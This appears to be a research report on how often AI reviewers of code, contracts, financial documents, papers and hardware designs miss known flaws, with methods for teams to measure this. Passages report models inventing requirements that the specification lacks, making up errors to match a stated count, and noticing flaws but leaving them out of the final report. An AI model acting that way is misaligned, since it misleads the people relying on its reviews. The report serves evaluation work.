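The tests used different models, prompts and judges, and none varied one factor at a time, so any explanation of the gap between 1% and two thirds is partly inference. Three differences in the work itself probably matter most.

One factor in how much a reviewer misses is how far the evidence lies from the changed lines. In the experiment from *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (Jin and Chen, 2026), which Farrag repeated, the reviewer gets a short function and a description of what it should do, so everything the reviewer needs is on one page. In a large codebase, a one-line change that lets a new caller use an existing function can look harmless until the reviewer opens that function and sees that it never checks permissions. Zheng and colleagues attribute 23% of misses to dependencies of this kind, such as effects on other files. All three models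 in the Airbnb study consistently missed flaws in which user input passed through several services before doing harm.

Another factor is whether the code's intended behavior is written down. Jin and Chen ask whether a program meets a stated requirement, so a buggy program contradicts that requirement. But a pull request rarely states every rule it must follow, so the reviewer has to infer some. The Airbnb models missed leaks of internal-only data because nothing in the code showed which fields were internal. A more capable model would have the same problem, but a list of those fields might solve it.

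The third factor is whether the flaws have already survived other checks. Tests and human reviewers remove the easy flaws first, so a reviewer that comes after them faces a harder mix. Suppose a codebase has 70 easy flaws, of which an AI reviewer catches 90%, and 30 hard ones, of which it catches 30%. It catches 72 of the 100. Now suppose people review the code first and remove 63 of the easy flaws and 6 of the hard ones. The AI reviewer then catches 13 or 14 of the remaining 31, about 44%. Its miss rate has doubled from 28% to 56%, even though it is just as good at catching each kind of flaw.

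Two earlier results fit this account. The best reviewer that Yang and colleagues tested did worse on bugs that people had merged without noticing than on bugs they had spotted. The models in Farrag's study missed about 1% of the bugs in the answer key, but roughly half of the defects that the benchmark's own tests had failed to catch. The programs were equally short in both cases, so length alone can't explain the difference.

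Progress in AI also accounts for some of the gap. Farrag's models are newer than those in *CR-Bench-v2*, and today's best models might do better on the same 174 pull requests.

### Choosing a published figure and replacing it

The table sets out the main results. The ranges cover the different models or setups in each test.

| Source | Work reviewed | Flaws | Missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
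| Farrag | Short functions with a written requirement | Bugs that fail tests | About 1% | 4–6% of correct programs |
| Zheng and colleagues | Pull requests under discussion | Points that human reviewers raised | 37–66% | 38–54% of findings |
| Linux Foundation | Linux kernel patches | Bugs fixed after merging | 46% | Under 20%, by a rough check |
| Khurana and Liman-Tinguiri | Pull requests at Airbnb | Vulnerabilities found in production | 48–83% | Not measured |
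| Pereira and colleagues | Pull requests in Python projects | Bugs reported after merging | 66–93% | 10–47% of comments |

The false alarm figures cannot be compared with one another. Only Farrag's is a share of sound items, which is the rate used in the formula for residual risk.

A team choosing a figure should first consider what checks happen before the AI review. If tests and people have already checked the code, the closest figures are those for bugs that escaped into production. If the AI reviewer goes first, the code will also contain easier flaws, so those figures will probably be too pessimistic. The team should then check how closely each test matches its own review in the kind of flaw, the model, and what the tool can read besides the changed lines. If two tests each match in part, planning for the whole range between their figures is safer.

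Suppose a team runs an AI reviewer on a Python web service as the last check before merging. *CR-Bench-v2* matches the service's language and the kind of bug, but the team's tool can read the whole codebase, which makes it more like Sashiko. A miss rate of 46% to 67% is a reasonable range for planning. If 5% of the changes that reach the reviewer are flawed and it flags 10% of sound ones, the residual risk after a clean review is 2.6% to 3.8%. With the 1% miss rate from short functions, the same calculation would give 0.06%, which is at least forty times too low.

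Even the closest published figure is only a temporary substitute for a company's own miss rate. In the Airbnb study, the miss rate on the same 40 pull requests ranged from 48% to 83% depending on the model. The best model also varied by task. GPT-5.5 scored best on pull requests and Sonnet scored best on existing code, although chance could explain Sonnet's lead. No public benchmark includes a company's own permission rules or internal libraries.

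A team whose bug tickets link to the fixes can build its own set of flaws with little work, using the method from Khurana and Liman-Tinguiri's second test. A flaw should be present in the code just before the fix and absent just after. They had a model look for each reported vulnerability in both versions, and kept only those it found before the fix but not after. This avoids the slow process of tracing each flaw to the change that introduced it. To measure review of new changes, though, a team still has to do that tracing, and someone has to confirm the result.

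The team should then run the reviewer as it does in production, with the same prompt, reporting threshold and access to files. It should repeat the run several times because the same input can produce different findings, according to Sashiko's documentation. It helps to record misses in clean reviews separately from misses where the reviewer flagged something else, because only a clean review leaves the author with no reason to look again. Forty past bugs are enough to distinguish a 1% miss rate from a 50% one, but too few to distinguish two products whose miss rates differ by ten percentage points.

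## How much is missed in contracts, long documents and designs

In recent tests on contracts, financial reports and scientific papers, the best AI reviewer usually missed between a fifth and two fifths of the known flaws. Most models missed under 4% of the bugs in small hardware designs, which are more like short functions. As with code, the miss rate depends heavily on the kind of flaw and on how far apart the pieces of evidence for it are.

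### Finding a clause, judging it and noticing that it is absent

A contract reviewer has to find the clauses on a given matter, judge whether they are right, and notice when a necessary clause is missing. A model that does well at one of these tasks may do badly at another.

*ContractEval* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested how well 19 models find 41 types of clause, such as renewal terms and license grants, in 102 commercial contracts. For each contract and clause type, the model had to quote the relevant sentences or answer "no related clause". About 30% of the 4,128 questions had a clause to find. A wrong "no related clause" has the same effect as a wrong clean review, because the lawyer has no quotation to check.

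The rate of these wrong answers ranged from zero for Gemma 3 4B to 30.6% for a compressed version of Qwen3 8B, and was between 1.1% and 7.2% for the four commercial models. Liu and colleagues define the rate as a share of all test cases, but 30.6% is too high for that. Only about 30% of the cases contain a clause, and the Qwen model found many of them, so the rates must be shares of the cases that contain a clause.

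A model can keep this rate low by quoting something every time. The last three columns of the table show the effect, using approximate figures calculated from the published F1 and F2 scores (F2 gives recall more weight than F1 does).

| Model | Wrong "no related clause" | Quotes the whole clause when there is one | Quotes something when there is none | Chance that a clause exists after "no related clause" |
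|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.1% | 70% | 49% | 1% |
| GPT-4.1 | 7.1% | 69% | 20% | 4% |
| Qwen3 8B, compressed | 30.6% | 35% | 6% | 12% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.0% | 31% | 85% | 0% |

Gemma's perfect score means little, because the model quoted something for about 85% of the questions where the right answer was "no related clause". When there was a related clause, it quoted the whole clause only 31% of the time. GPT-4.1 rarely answered that there was no clause when there was one, but it failed to quote the full text in about 31% of cases. Most of its failures were incomplete or wrong quotations, which a lawyer can catch only by opening the contract.

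All five Qwen3 models tested with and without reasoning gave wrong "no related clause" answers less often when they reasoned first, but four of the five also got a lower F1 score. For the compressed Qwen3 8B in the table, reasoning lowered the rate of wrong "no related clause" answers from 30.6% to 12.5% and the F1 score from 0.475 to 0.187. All of these models date from around mid-2025 or earlier, so newer ones may well do better.

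The final check that lawyers make before signing involves more judgement. *ContractScrub*, the test with about 68 defects per contract, covers errors such as misused defined terms, incorrect references and inconsistent language. Only one model had a macro average recall above 0.60. A macro average normally gives each category of error equal weight, however many errors it contains. If overall recall were also 0.60, a reviewer would miss about 27 defects in an average contract. The same models do well on general tests of seemingly related skills, so a buyer can't infer recall on contracts from those scores. A contract with none of these errors can still be a bad deal for the client, and the test doesn't measure that.

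A missing clause can be very expensive. *Better Call CLAUSE* (Roy Choudhury, Chandramouli and colleagues, 2025) cites *Perini Corp. v. Greate Bay Hotel & Casino*, in which the contract did not waive consequential damages, meaning indirect losses such as lost profits. This led to a liability of $14.5 million, over twenty times the fee.

One study had models plant flaws in contracts, including omissions of necessary terms, and then asked four other models whether each contract contained any discrepancy. On one set of contracts with omissions, Gemini 2.5 Flash answered yes for 96% of the altered contracts. Its published accuracy and precision imply that it also answered yes for about 95% of the unaltered ones, so its rare clean verdicts carried almost no information. GPT-4o mini was right only 34% of the time, which is worse than guessing. Each model scored about the same on omissions as on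 most other flaws, so the test doesn't show that omissions are harder to notice. The four models are also small or old by current standards.

A team can make missing clauses easier to notice by listing the clauses that each type of contract must have and asking the reviewer about them one at a time. This is the task in the table above, and an answer of "no related clause" now serves as the warning. The more serious mistake is then to quote something irrelevant when the clause is absent. Gemini 2.5 Pro did this in about 49% of such cases and GPT-4.1 in about 20%, so Gemini 2.5 Pro is the worse choice for this job, even though it gives fewer wrong "no related clause" answers. Someone should read each quotation to confirm that it is the required clause.

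### Contradictions between distant sections

A reader can find some flaws only by comparing two clauses. In one test contract, a section sent all disputes to arbitration in Singapore, while another gave a Tokyo court exclusive jurisdiction over termination.

Fukui (2026), in *A Universal Cliff and a Design Fingerprint*, planted four such contradictions in each of four long documents: a software license agreement, a fund prospectus and two technical specifications. Ten models or settings reviewed each document in two ways. In the first, a single model read the whole document. In the second, five copies of the model each reviewed different sections without knowing about the rest, and the system merged their findings into one report. Some commercial tools divide long documents similarly, often without telling the user.

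Nine of the ten models missed between 21% and 38% of the contradictions when a single copy read the whole document, and between 74% and 100% when five copies shared the work. Of these nine, Claude Opus 4.7 with extended reasoning had the smallest increase, from 23% to 74%. The tenth, Llama 3.3 70B, missed 96% even when a single copy read everything.

Fukui also ran the divided reviews on copies without the contradictions. Grok-4 and DeepSeek-R1 reported no contradictions in either version, so a clean review from these models was no evidence that the sections agreed.

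In the original experiment, the instructions assigned sections by names that didn't match the documents. Fukui corrected this and reran the experiment on two documents with Opus 4.7, with the two halves of each contradiction assigned to different copies of the model. The model found 87.5% of the contradictions when it read everything and 15% when the work was divided, so the mismatched names don't explain the drop.

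The exact rates are less certain than the size of the drop. One researcher devised all sixteen contradictions, and a model judged whether each report identified them by reading only the report's first 8,000 characters. The set-up may also have distracted the models. In one divided review, the copies of Grok-4 ended by discussing an absent colleague instead of the contract. In another, two copies of Opus privately noted that the contract's terms all favored one party, but the final report flagged none of the four contradictions. Some findings may therefore be lost when the results are merged, as well as when the work is divided.

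Dividing a document can still help a model find flaws that lie in one place. He, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Are Large Language Models Reliable Reviewers?*, built a test from 973 financial documents, mostly in Chinese. In one experiment with five open models or settings, reviewing the text in chunks raised the average share of flaws found from 28% to 38%. But the share of findings that were right fell from 37% to 15%, and they concluded that reviewing whole documents worked better overall.

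A tool can combine the two methods by reviewing each section closely and then having one model read the whole document for contradictions. Buyers should ask whether any single model reads the full text. They can check by planting a few contradictions between the opening and closing sections of an old contract. If the tool finds errors within sections but misses all the planted contradictions, its clean reviews are not evidence that the sections agree.

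### Length, position and errors that nobody planted

For *On Finding Inconsistencies in Documents* (Lovering, Ebner and colleagues, 2026), financial experts inserted one inconsistency into each of 375 documents. Eleven models then listed every inconsistency they could find. GPT-5 found the most inserted inconsistencies (64%), followed by Gemini 2.5 Pro (61%).

Recall was generally lower for longer documents. The table shows GPT-5's results by document length, measured in tokens (the pieces of text that a model processes). A thousand tokens is about 750 English words.

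| Documents | Average length in tokens | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| US labor statistics reports | 10,000 | 87% |
| Reports on planned bond sales | 12,000 | 67% |
| Quarterly company filings | 63,000 | 73% |
| Nonfiction books | 109,000 | 52% |
| Municipal bond disclosures | 123,000 | 43% |

Factors other than length also matter, since GPT-5 did better on company filings than on much shorter bond reports. Lovering and colleagues found that recall for the two best models fell by 2.6 percentage points for every extra 10,000 tokens, after allowing for document source and error type. On that estimate, recall would be 13 points lower on a 60,000-token contract than on a 10,000-token one. This is a correlation, and longer documents may be harder for other reasons.

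GPT-5 found about 70% of the errors in numbers or reasoning but only 54% of the structural ones, such as a reference to the wrong table or a missing piece of expected information. In 78 documents, every model missed the inserted error, and the largest group of these errors was structural. Contracts rely heavily on cross-references, so a contract test should include many structural errors.

Recall was often lower on errors that nobody had planted. Analysts had already found real errors, mostly in long tables, in a separate set of 45 financial reports. The best models found only 7% to 11% of these. Another sample had 25 research papers, each with an inconsistency that its authors later corrected, and GPT-5 found 12 of them. Both samples are small, but they suggest that the 64% is too optimistic for some kinds of document.

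The models also found real errors that people had overlooked. On a sample of the financial documents and books, experts judged 52.5% of GPT-5's findings to be genuine inconsistencies. On 50 research papers, 136 of its 196 findings were genuine. This makes GPT-5 useful, since experts said that checking the tables in similar financial reports takes them four hours on average. But because the originals already contained errors, finding the one inserted error doesn't show that a model found them all.

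Lovering and colleagues also ran the models on drafts of their own paper. The models found five inconsistencies, including a test set that had 375 documents in one place and 420 in another. Kensho's *On Finding Inconsistencies in Documents* (2025), a web page about the same work, reports that a person then found one more, an appendix table with its columns in the wrong order, which several models had missed in several runs. The models had found five of the six known errors, but their true recall could be lower because nobody knows how many others remained.

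Errors in the middle of a document may be easier to miss. He and colleagues compared nine models' scores on the beginning, middle and end of documents. Qwen3 14B scored 22.7 at the beginning, 13.1 in the middle and 20.6 at the end. Six of the nine models scored lowest in the middle, and most scored highest at the end. The researchers suggest that models, like people, pay more attention to what comes first and last.

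The evidence for this is fairly weak. The paper doesn't say what the scores measure, and many are close to zero. GPT-3.5 Turbo did best in the middle, and another model improved steadily from beginning to end. Different parts of a document may also contain different kinds of error. The study by Lovering and colleagues can't settle the question. About three-quarters of GPT-5's findings were in the first half, but that could be because the study's experts put most of the errors there.

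A fairer test would plant one flaw in a contract whose sections can be reordered, then make three copies with the flawed section near the beginning, in the middle and near the end. Any consistent difference in recall between the copies would come from position. Detecting a small effect would take several hundred flaws. If recall is lowest in the middle, the team can add a separate review of the middle sections.

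He and colleagues also compared models with people. Two second-year finance students reviewed 100 of the documents and found 61% of the general errors, 45% of those that required financial knowledge and 44% of those that required reasoning across the text. GPT-4o found 79%, 52% and 57%, respectively. But over 80% of the students' findings were right, compared with 28% to 43% of GPT-4o's. GPT-4o may have had an advantage because it had written the errors. On a small set of English documents, GPT-5 found 50% of the errors, and 57% of its findings were right.

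### How severity affects recall

Zubeldia and colleagues used 15 astrophysics papers and 15 machine learning papers for their test of subtle, clear and blatant errors. The table shows the average recall of the reviewers they tested, excluding two that caught almost nothing. The first figure in each cell is for astrophysics and the second is for machine learning.

| Kind of error | Subtle | Clear | Blatant |
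|---|---|---|---|
| Citations | 9%, 22% | 13%, 31% | 24%, 52% |
| Numbers | 54%, 57% | 59%, 70% | 72%, 71% |
| Mathematics | 47%, 55% | 40%, 59% | 59%, 64% |
| General | 54%, 71% | 41%, 45% | 69%, 81% |

Recall didn't always rise with severity. Among the general errors, reviewers noticed typos, which were classed as "subtle", more often than "clear" errors such as a mismatch between a paper's methods and its results. The kind of error often mattered more than its severity. In both fields, the reviewers caught a larger share of the subtle errors in numbers than of the blatant errors in citations. A clean review from one of these tools would therefore be better evidence that the totals add up than that the cited sources support the text.

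Severity here means how visible an error is, not how much harm it does. A slightly wrong interest rate in a loan agreement would be subtle on this scale but could cost more than a blatant contradiction in the introduction. A team that plants flaws should rate each one for visibility and harm. Otherwise, high recall on obvious mistakes could hide low recall on the most harmful ones.

Citation errors are hard to catch because the evidence is often in another document. Zubeldia and colleagues built a reviewer called Skepthical that always retrieves the cited papers it checks. It caught 47% of the citation errors in astrophysics, while no other system caught more than 27%. Claude Code, a general-purpose agent, could also download cited papers but never did. In machine learning, where the models seemed to know the literature better, three other systems did slightly better than Skepthical. If a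 contract refers to a statute or another agreement, buyers have reason to ask whether the tool always opens that document or is only able to.

The instructions also made a large difference. With a one-sentence request for a referee report, Claude Code caught 29% of the errors in astrophysics. With detailed instructions, the same model and tools caught 61%, partly because the agent started writing small programs to check the numbers. Among models working without tools, GPT-5.5 caught 61% with either set of instructions, while Gemini 3.1 Pro rose from 12% with the one-sentence request to 37% with detailed instructions.

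The best systems missed 29% of the errors in astrophysics papers and 19% in machine learning papers. The papers were at most 20 pages long, so systems may miss a larger share of the errors in a long report or contract.

### Hardware designs

Hardware engineers describe a chip's logic in code, often in a language called Verilog, and simulate it before anyone makes the chip. Mahmud tested whether models can find bugs in this code just by reading it. The test has 114 small designs, called modules, each in a correct and a buggy version. In 97 pairs, the bug came from a language model's failed attempt to write the module, and engineers planted the other 17 bugs by hand. Each of the twelve models saw the specification and one version at a time, and had to say whether that version was correct.

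The labels came from simulation, but six of the modules labeled buggy were correct and had failed only because of quirks in the simulation. These six accounted for half of the apparent misses before Mahmud removed them.

After the correction, the twelve models together missed 59 bugs and wrongly rejected correct modules 325 times. Some models misapplied the rules of Verilog, and others invented timing or coding-style requirements that weren't in the specification. All twelve models got one module wrong because its specification conflicted with the official solution.

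The modules were only 6 to 134 lines long, and each came with a written specification. A full chip has many modules, and some bugs arise only from how they interact. The low miss rates therefore don't indicate how much a model would miss in a complete design.

Testing only on synthetic bugs would have made the models look even better, with a miss rate about a third of the one for real bugs. For 42 of the designs, Mahmud also tested versions with one automatically inserted bug, such as a swapped operator. The twelve models together missed the real bug in 28 of 504 cases (5.6%) and the synthetic bug in 9 of 504 (1.8%). They rejected the correct versions about equally often in both tests.

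Asking for reasons before the verdict made several models more accurate. With the standard prompt, the model gave its verdict first and then a short explanation. With the revised prompt, it traced the logic step by step before giving its verdict. The table shows the results for seven of the twelve models. Each module is 0.9% of the total, so differences of one or two points may be chance.

| Model | Missed, verdict first | Missed, reasons first | Correct modules rejected, verdict first | Correct modules rejected, reasons first |
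|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.9% | 0.0% | 5.3% | 3.5% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 3.5% | 1.8% | 1.8% | 3.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 3.5% | 3.5% | 28.9% | 19.3% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 3.5% | 3.5% | 38.6% | 15.8% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 2.6% | 14.0% | 53.5% | 18.4% |
| GPT-4.1 | 1.8% | 8.8% | 58.8% | 19.3% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 26.3% | 36.0% | 41.2% | 28.9% |

Mahmud tested the two prompt changes separately and together on GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1 mini and Gemma 4. Moving the reasons before the verdict raised average accuracy by 8 percentage points. Telling the models to trace the logic but still give the verdict first lowered it by about 1 point. Making both changes raised it by 13 points. With the standard prompt, models sometimes contradicted their own verdicts. For example, Gemma 4 called one module correct and then explained why it was buggy. Such contradictions occurred in 15 answers, and the revised prompt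 fixed all of them.

But for three of the weaker models, the gain came with more misses. In the earlier example of 1,000 designs, one in ten buggy, GPT-4.1 cleared about 373, and 0.5% of those were buggy. With reasons first, it would clear about 735, and 1.2% would be buggy. Engineers would have about 360 fewer flagged modules to investigate, but about seven more bugs would get through. That may be acceptable if simulation follows, but not if the review is the last check. A team that changes its prompt should measure the miss rate again, even if overall accuracy has improved.

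Mahmud also checked whether the models rejected buggy modules for the right reason. Two models judged the explanations, a third settled disagreements, and a person checked any explanations judged false. Across all twelve reviewers, 94% of the explanations identified the real bug. Llama 3.3 70B did much worse, rejecting 74% of the buggy modules but identifying the bug in only 41%. An engineer who followed its incorrect explanations could change working code and leave the bug in place.

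### Engineering drawings

Little evidence shows how much AI reviewers miss in floor plans, circuit schematics and other drawings. Benchmarks such as AEC-Bench have begun to include drawing review, but there are few published miss rates for known flaws in real drawings.

Results from text can't be used to estimate how much AI reviewers miss in drawings, because a model has to read a drawing's symbols, lines and dimensions correctly before it can compare them with anything. Lovering and colleagues did not test errors in figures or charts, He and colleagues excluded visual elements such as seals and signatures, and Mahmud gave the models hardware designs as code.

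Reading errors add to the misses. Suppose a model reads 95% of the dimensions on a drawing correctly and can find a certain flaw only by comparing two of them. If the reading errors are independent, it reads both correctly about 90% of the time. If it then notices 80% of the conflicts between correctly read dimensions, its recall for such flaws is about 72%, unless a misreading happens to reveal a conflict.

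A team can measure the two steps separately. Old revisions make good test items because the earlier issue of a drawing often has an error that the next one corrects. To test the first step, the team asks the model to list the relevant dimensions or connections, then compares the list with the drawing. To test the second, the team gives the model a correct list and checks whether it finds the error. If the model does poorly on the first step, the team can try sharper images, smaller sections of the drawing or a different model. If it does poorly on the second, the team can try better instructions or an automatic rule.

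If the design software can export components and connections as data, reviewing that file avoids most of the difficulty of reading the drawing. The team still has to check the drawing, since a label can be missing or illegible on the sheet even when the data is right. Until the team has measured recall on its own drawings, a clean AI review doesn't justify skipping an engineer's check.

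## Testing whether a reviewer stops too early

An AI reviewer can miss a flaw because it can't recognize the flaw, or because it stops early, before reporting every flaw it could have found. A follow-up question may be enough to recover the flaws missed by stopping early. Finding flaws that the model can't recognize takes a better model, more information or a person.

A reviewer may stop looking for flaws after finding one. Experiments on radiologists show how to test a model for this.

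### Satisfaction of search in people

In 1962, Tuddenham proposed that radiologists who find one abnormality feel satisfied that they understand the image and stop looking. The name "satisfaction of search" comes from this explanation, but researchers now use it to mean that finding one target makes people more likely to miss another, whatever the reason. Adamo and colleagues report that the effect can account for up to a third of certain errors in reading medical images.

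Researchers ran experimental tests about thirty years later. They took an X-ray with a real abnormality and made a copy with a simulated nodule added. The two images were otherwise identical, so if radiologists missed the real abnormality more often in the copy, the nodule was the cause.

In *Satisfaction of search*, Hollingworth, Niu and colleagues (2026) applied the same idea to faint faces hidden in photographs of forests. Each photograph came in three versions, with an easy face, a hard face or both. Participants had to find every face, with an average of 30 seconds per photograph. The table shows how often they found the hard face.

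| Participants | Hard face alone | Same hard face with an easy one |
|---|---|---|
| 60 people with no radiology experience | 58.3% | 48.1% |
| 18 radiologists | 68.5% | 50.0% |

The size of the effect depends on the scoring method as well as the task. Adamo and colleagues show that the same results can give an effect from 0.93 to 1.63 standard deviations, depending on which trials researchers count.

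Researchers also disagree about the cause. An early test gave evidence against Tuddenham's explanation, because radiologists spent as long on images with two abnormalities as on images with one. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception*, a 2016 review, calls the idea of an early exit incorrect. But total time includes time spent reporting the first find. Hollingworth and colleagues subtracted that reporting time for the participants without radiology experience. These participants searched for 12.8 seconds in total when they found the easy face and missed the hard one, compared with 16.5 seconds when the hard face was the only one and they missed it. Participants who tended to search longer after a find also found more of the hard faces.

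Another explanation is that finding one target biases people toward similar ones. In simulated baggage searches, participants missed fewer second items when the two items were alike, and fewest when they were identical. In *The Attentional Template Theory of Multiple-target Search Errors*, Adamo and Schmidt (2024) propose that the first find becomes the template for what people look for next.

Finding the first target may also use up attention and memory. People miss fewer second targets if the experimenter removes the first one after they find it. In one study of chest X-rays, radiologists had looked directly at about 90% of the abnormalities they missed, which is hard to explain by early stopping alone.

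All of these causes may contribute to the effect. *Identifying and reducing satisfaction of search errors* (Mitroff, Clark and Cain, 2010) reports that it disappears when people can easily tell targets from everything else in the image.

### What would count as the same pattern in a model

Unlike a radiologist searching a scan, a language model that receives a whole contract at once has processed all of it before writing its first finding, so it can't leave the last page unread. It can still end its reasoning or its list of findings early, and an agent that chooses which files to open can also stop opening them too soon.

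A model would show the equivalent of satisfaction of search if it missed a given flaw more often when the document also contained another flaw, with everything else equal. Low recall on documents with many flaws doesn't by itself show this, because those flaws may be harder to find.

Stopping after finding another flaw can't explain most of the misses in the Airbnb study, because those were clean reviews, in which the model reported no flaws.

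### Recall on files with more planted flaws

Pushkar, Kumar and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Single Bugs*, come closest to testing this in models. They took real source files in C, C++, JavaScript and Python, each 7,500 to 10,000 tokens long, and had Qwen2.5-32B add one, three, five or nine vulnerabilities to each, producing 1,000 files for each number of vulnerabilities in each language. Five models then reviewed the files. The prompt defined 25 common types of vulnerability and asked for a list of all the types present, with nothing else.

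The table shows the results for Llama 3.3 70B in two of the languages. A list is complete if it exactly matches the answer key. The fourth column shows how many lists in C would be complete if the model caught each flaw independently at its single-flaw rate of 94.4%.

| Flaws per file | Recall, C | Complete lists, C | Complete lists expected, C | Recall, Python | Complete lists, Python |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
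| 1 | 94.4% | 94.4% | 94% | 51.1% | 50.5% |
| 3 | 62.2% | 33.6% | 84% | 40.1% | 22.9% |
| 5 | 54.3% | 16.2% | 75% | 50.6% | 17.9% |
| 9 | 46.4% | 5.1% | 60% | 59.4% | 18.9% |

In C, recall fell by half and complete lists of flaws almost disappeared. In C++ and JavaScript, all five models also had much lower recall on code with nine flaws than on code with one. Pushkar and colleagues conclude that models effectively stop after finding a few issues.

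In *MultiVulnBench*, a successor presented at the ICML conference in 2026, Gupta, Pushkar and colleagues call this "count bias" and describe it as universal. The new paper is not independent confirmation, because it shares four authors with the earlier one and quotes the same scores for Mistral Small 3.2 on JavaScript.

The results don't establish that the models stopped too early, because the files with more flaws may have differed in other ways. For example, some of the intended flaws may be missing. Pushkar and colleagues report no check that Qwen2.5-32B added every flaw it was told to add, and adding nine subtle vulnerabilities to a long file is much harder than adding one. If it added only five of the nine, a reviewer that found every flaw present would score 56%.

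The additional flaws may also have been harder to find. Before planting anything, Qwen2.5-32B listed the vulnerability types that could plausibly go into each file. A file that needs nine flaws may have to include types that fit the code less naturally than the type a file with only one flaw can get.

Suppose each file has one easy flaw, which Llama catches 94% of the time, and Llama catches each of the other flaws 40% of the time, regardless of how many there are. Its recall would then be 94%, 58%, 51% and 46% for files with one, three, five and nine flaws. These figures are close to the real ones for C, even though in this example finding one flaw doesn't affect the chance of finding another.

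Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that the vulnerability types were too uniform at some densities, which inflated the scores. Some files also seem to have been much easier than others. Llama's lists included all nine flaws 5.1% of the time, but would have done so only about 0.1% of the time if it had caught each flaw independently with a probability of 46.4%.

In files with three or more flaws, at least 99.8% of the flaw types each model reported were in the answer key. That is surprising, because the original files came from GitHub and nobody had checked them for existing vulnerabilities. The models may have been very cautious, or the scoring may have ignored any type outside the key.

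In Python, recall rose rather than fell as the number of flaws increased. Between three flaws and nine, Llama's recall went from 40% to 59%, and recall also rose for GPT-4o mini and both Qwen models. Mistral's published Python results are identical to its C results in every digit, presumably because of a copying error, so only four models have usable Python results. Those four completed 12.5% to 18.9% of their lists of nine, although Gupta and colleagues report single-digit percentages for every model and language. If finding one flaw generally made models less likely to find others, recall should have fallen in Python too, unless something about those files hid the effect.

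All five models date from 2024 or the first half of 2025, and the prompt did not let them reason in their answers. There is little evidence on whether 2026 frontier models behave the same way. *Benchmarking Mythos-Linked Bug Rediscovery* (2026) gave recent models the files that contained vulnerabilities publicly linked to Anthropic's Mythos model. Four of the vulnerabilities were not found by any model. GPT-5.5 found two, and no other model found more than one. The models often reported a different, plausible bug in the same file. They may have stopped looking at that point, or they may have been unable to find the real vulnerability however long they looked.

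For these older models, measured recall therefore fell in three of the four languages as planted flaws became denser. The experiment did not isolate whether finding one flaw caused a model to miss the next.

### Other reasons for a short list

A model may tend to write lists of a certain length. If it always reported four flaws, it would find at most 80% of five flaws and 44% of nine. This is easy to check, because recall multiplied by the number of planted flaws gives the average number found.

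| Model, on C files | 1 flaw | 3 flaws | 5 flaws | 9 flaws |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0.7 found | 0.7 found | 1.1 found | 1.3 found |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.9 found | 1.6 found | 2.0 found | 2.7 found |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.9 found | 1.9 found | 2.7 found | 4.2 found |

Qwen2.5-32B rarely reported more than one or two findings, so a habitual list length could explain much of its result. Llama's lists kept growing, so a habitual length can't explain its result.

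The prompt can also affect the length of the list. Yang (2026), in *Prompt Framing Distorts Count-Based Evaluation of LLM Error Detection*, had six models look for language errors in 123 short passages, each with three to seven errors. Some prompts didn't say how many errors there were, while others gave the correct number or one that was two too high or two too low. Raising the stated number by four, from the low one to the high one, lengthened the lists from the four GPT and Claude models by 3.3 to 3.7 errors. The lists from the two Gemini models barely changed in length, and these models reported too few errors under every prompt.

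Longer lists were not much more accurate. When the prompt gave the correct number of errors, the average score for reporting the right number rose by 0.22 on a scale from 0 to 1, but the score for correcting the right errors rose by only 0.04 on the same scale. In one passage with four errors, GPT-4o found one when the prompt gave no number. When the prompt said there were six, GPT-4o repeated that finding and made up five more. In another passage with four errors, Claude Haiku 4.5's list shrank from eleven items to two when the prompt said there were two errors.

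Models also differed when the prompt gave no number. On average, GPT-5.4 reported 7.3 too many errors and Gemini 3.1 Pro reported 2.8 too few. Grammar is very different from contracts or code, but the experiment is a good reason to check review prompts for numbers. An instruction to list the five most important issues could produce five findings whether the document has two flaws or twenty.

A reviewer may also report one example of a repeated fault and leave out the rest. Snyk (2026), which sells a code analyzer, suggests this explanation after testing Claude models on ten small JavaScript applications. The answer key was 44 findings from Snyk's own analyzer. In the largest application, Claude Opus 4.6 missed two of the three places where the code failed to limit its use of resources. It also missed every case of path traversal, a vulnerability that lets an attacker reach files outside the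 intended folder.

Stopping too early could explain the missing resource limits, but not the path traversal cases. Snyk gave credit for reporting the right type of fault anywhere in the application, so the model must have reported no examples at all. Stopping early also can't explain the results of Pushkar and colleagues, who asked models to name each type only once. A team can test for it directly by planting the same fault in five places and asking for every location. If the reviewer reports one and says that others are similar, the code's author can search for the rest, as long as the report describes the fault clearly enough.

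Some flaws that a reviewer finds during its search are missing from its final report. *ProReviewer* (Fang, Feng and Gurevych, 2026) presents an agent that reviews scientific papers and logs claims, questions and notes as it reads. In a test on 115 papers with one planted error each, its final reviews mentioned 27% of the errors, and the rate was the same for errors planted in the papers' conclusions.

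Fang and colleagues then read the logs for 50 of the conclusion errors that the reviews had left out. In 44% of these, the agent had recorded the inconsistency, but the final review listed other weaknesses instead. If the sample is typical, the agent noticed about 59% of the conclusion errors and reported fewer than half of those. A better way of choosing what to report might have helped with the errors the agent had already noticed, but more searching would not have.

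### An experiment that isolates the effect of another flaw

To find out whether one flaw causes a reviewer to miss another, a team can compare three versions of a document that all contain a target flaw, B. The first has only B, the second adds another flaw, A, and the third has a harmless edit where A would be.

For example, B could be a notice period that is 30 days in one clause of a contract and 60 days in another, and A could be a reference to a section that doesn't exist. The harmless edit would reword the same reference but leave it correct. Without this third version, the team couldn't tell whether a change in recall came from the flaw A or just from a change in the text.

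1. Choose documents like those the reviewer handles in practice, and remove as many existing flaws as possible. If the reviewer already finds other flaws in the version with only B, that version can't show what happens when B is alone.
2. Choose an A that the reviewer nearly always finds, and a B that it finds 50% to 80% of the time, so that recall has room to move either way.
3. Make sure that A doesn't reveal B, hide it or make it irrelevant. Put A before B in half of the documents and after it in the other half.
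4. Review each version in a new session, with the prompt, tools and settings that the team uses in production.
5. Record whether the reviewer reported B in every document, including those where it missed A.
6. Compare recall of B between the version with A and the version with the harmless edit.

The table shows how to read some possible results.

| B alone | B with harmless edit | B with flaw A | Likely meaning |
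|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 80% | 70% | Flaw A makes the reviewer miss B more often |
| 80% | 70% | 70% | The edited text affects recall, whether or not it is flawed |
| 80% | 80% | 80% | No sign of an effect |
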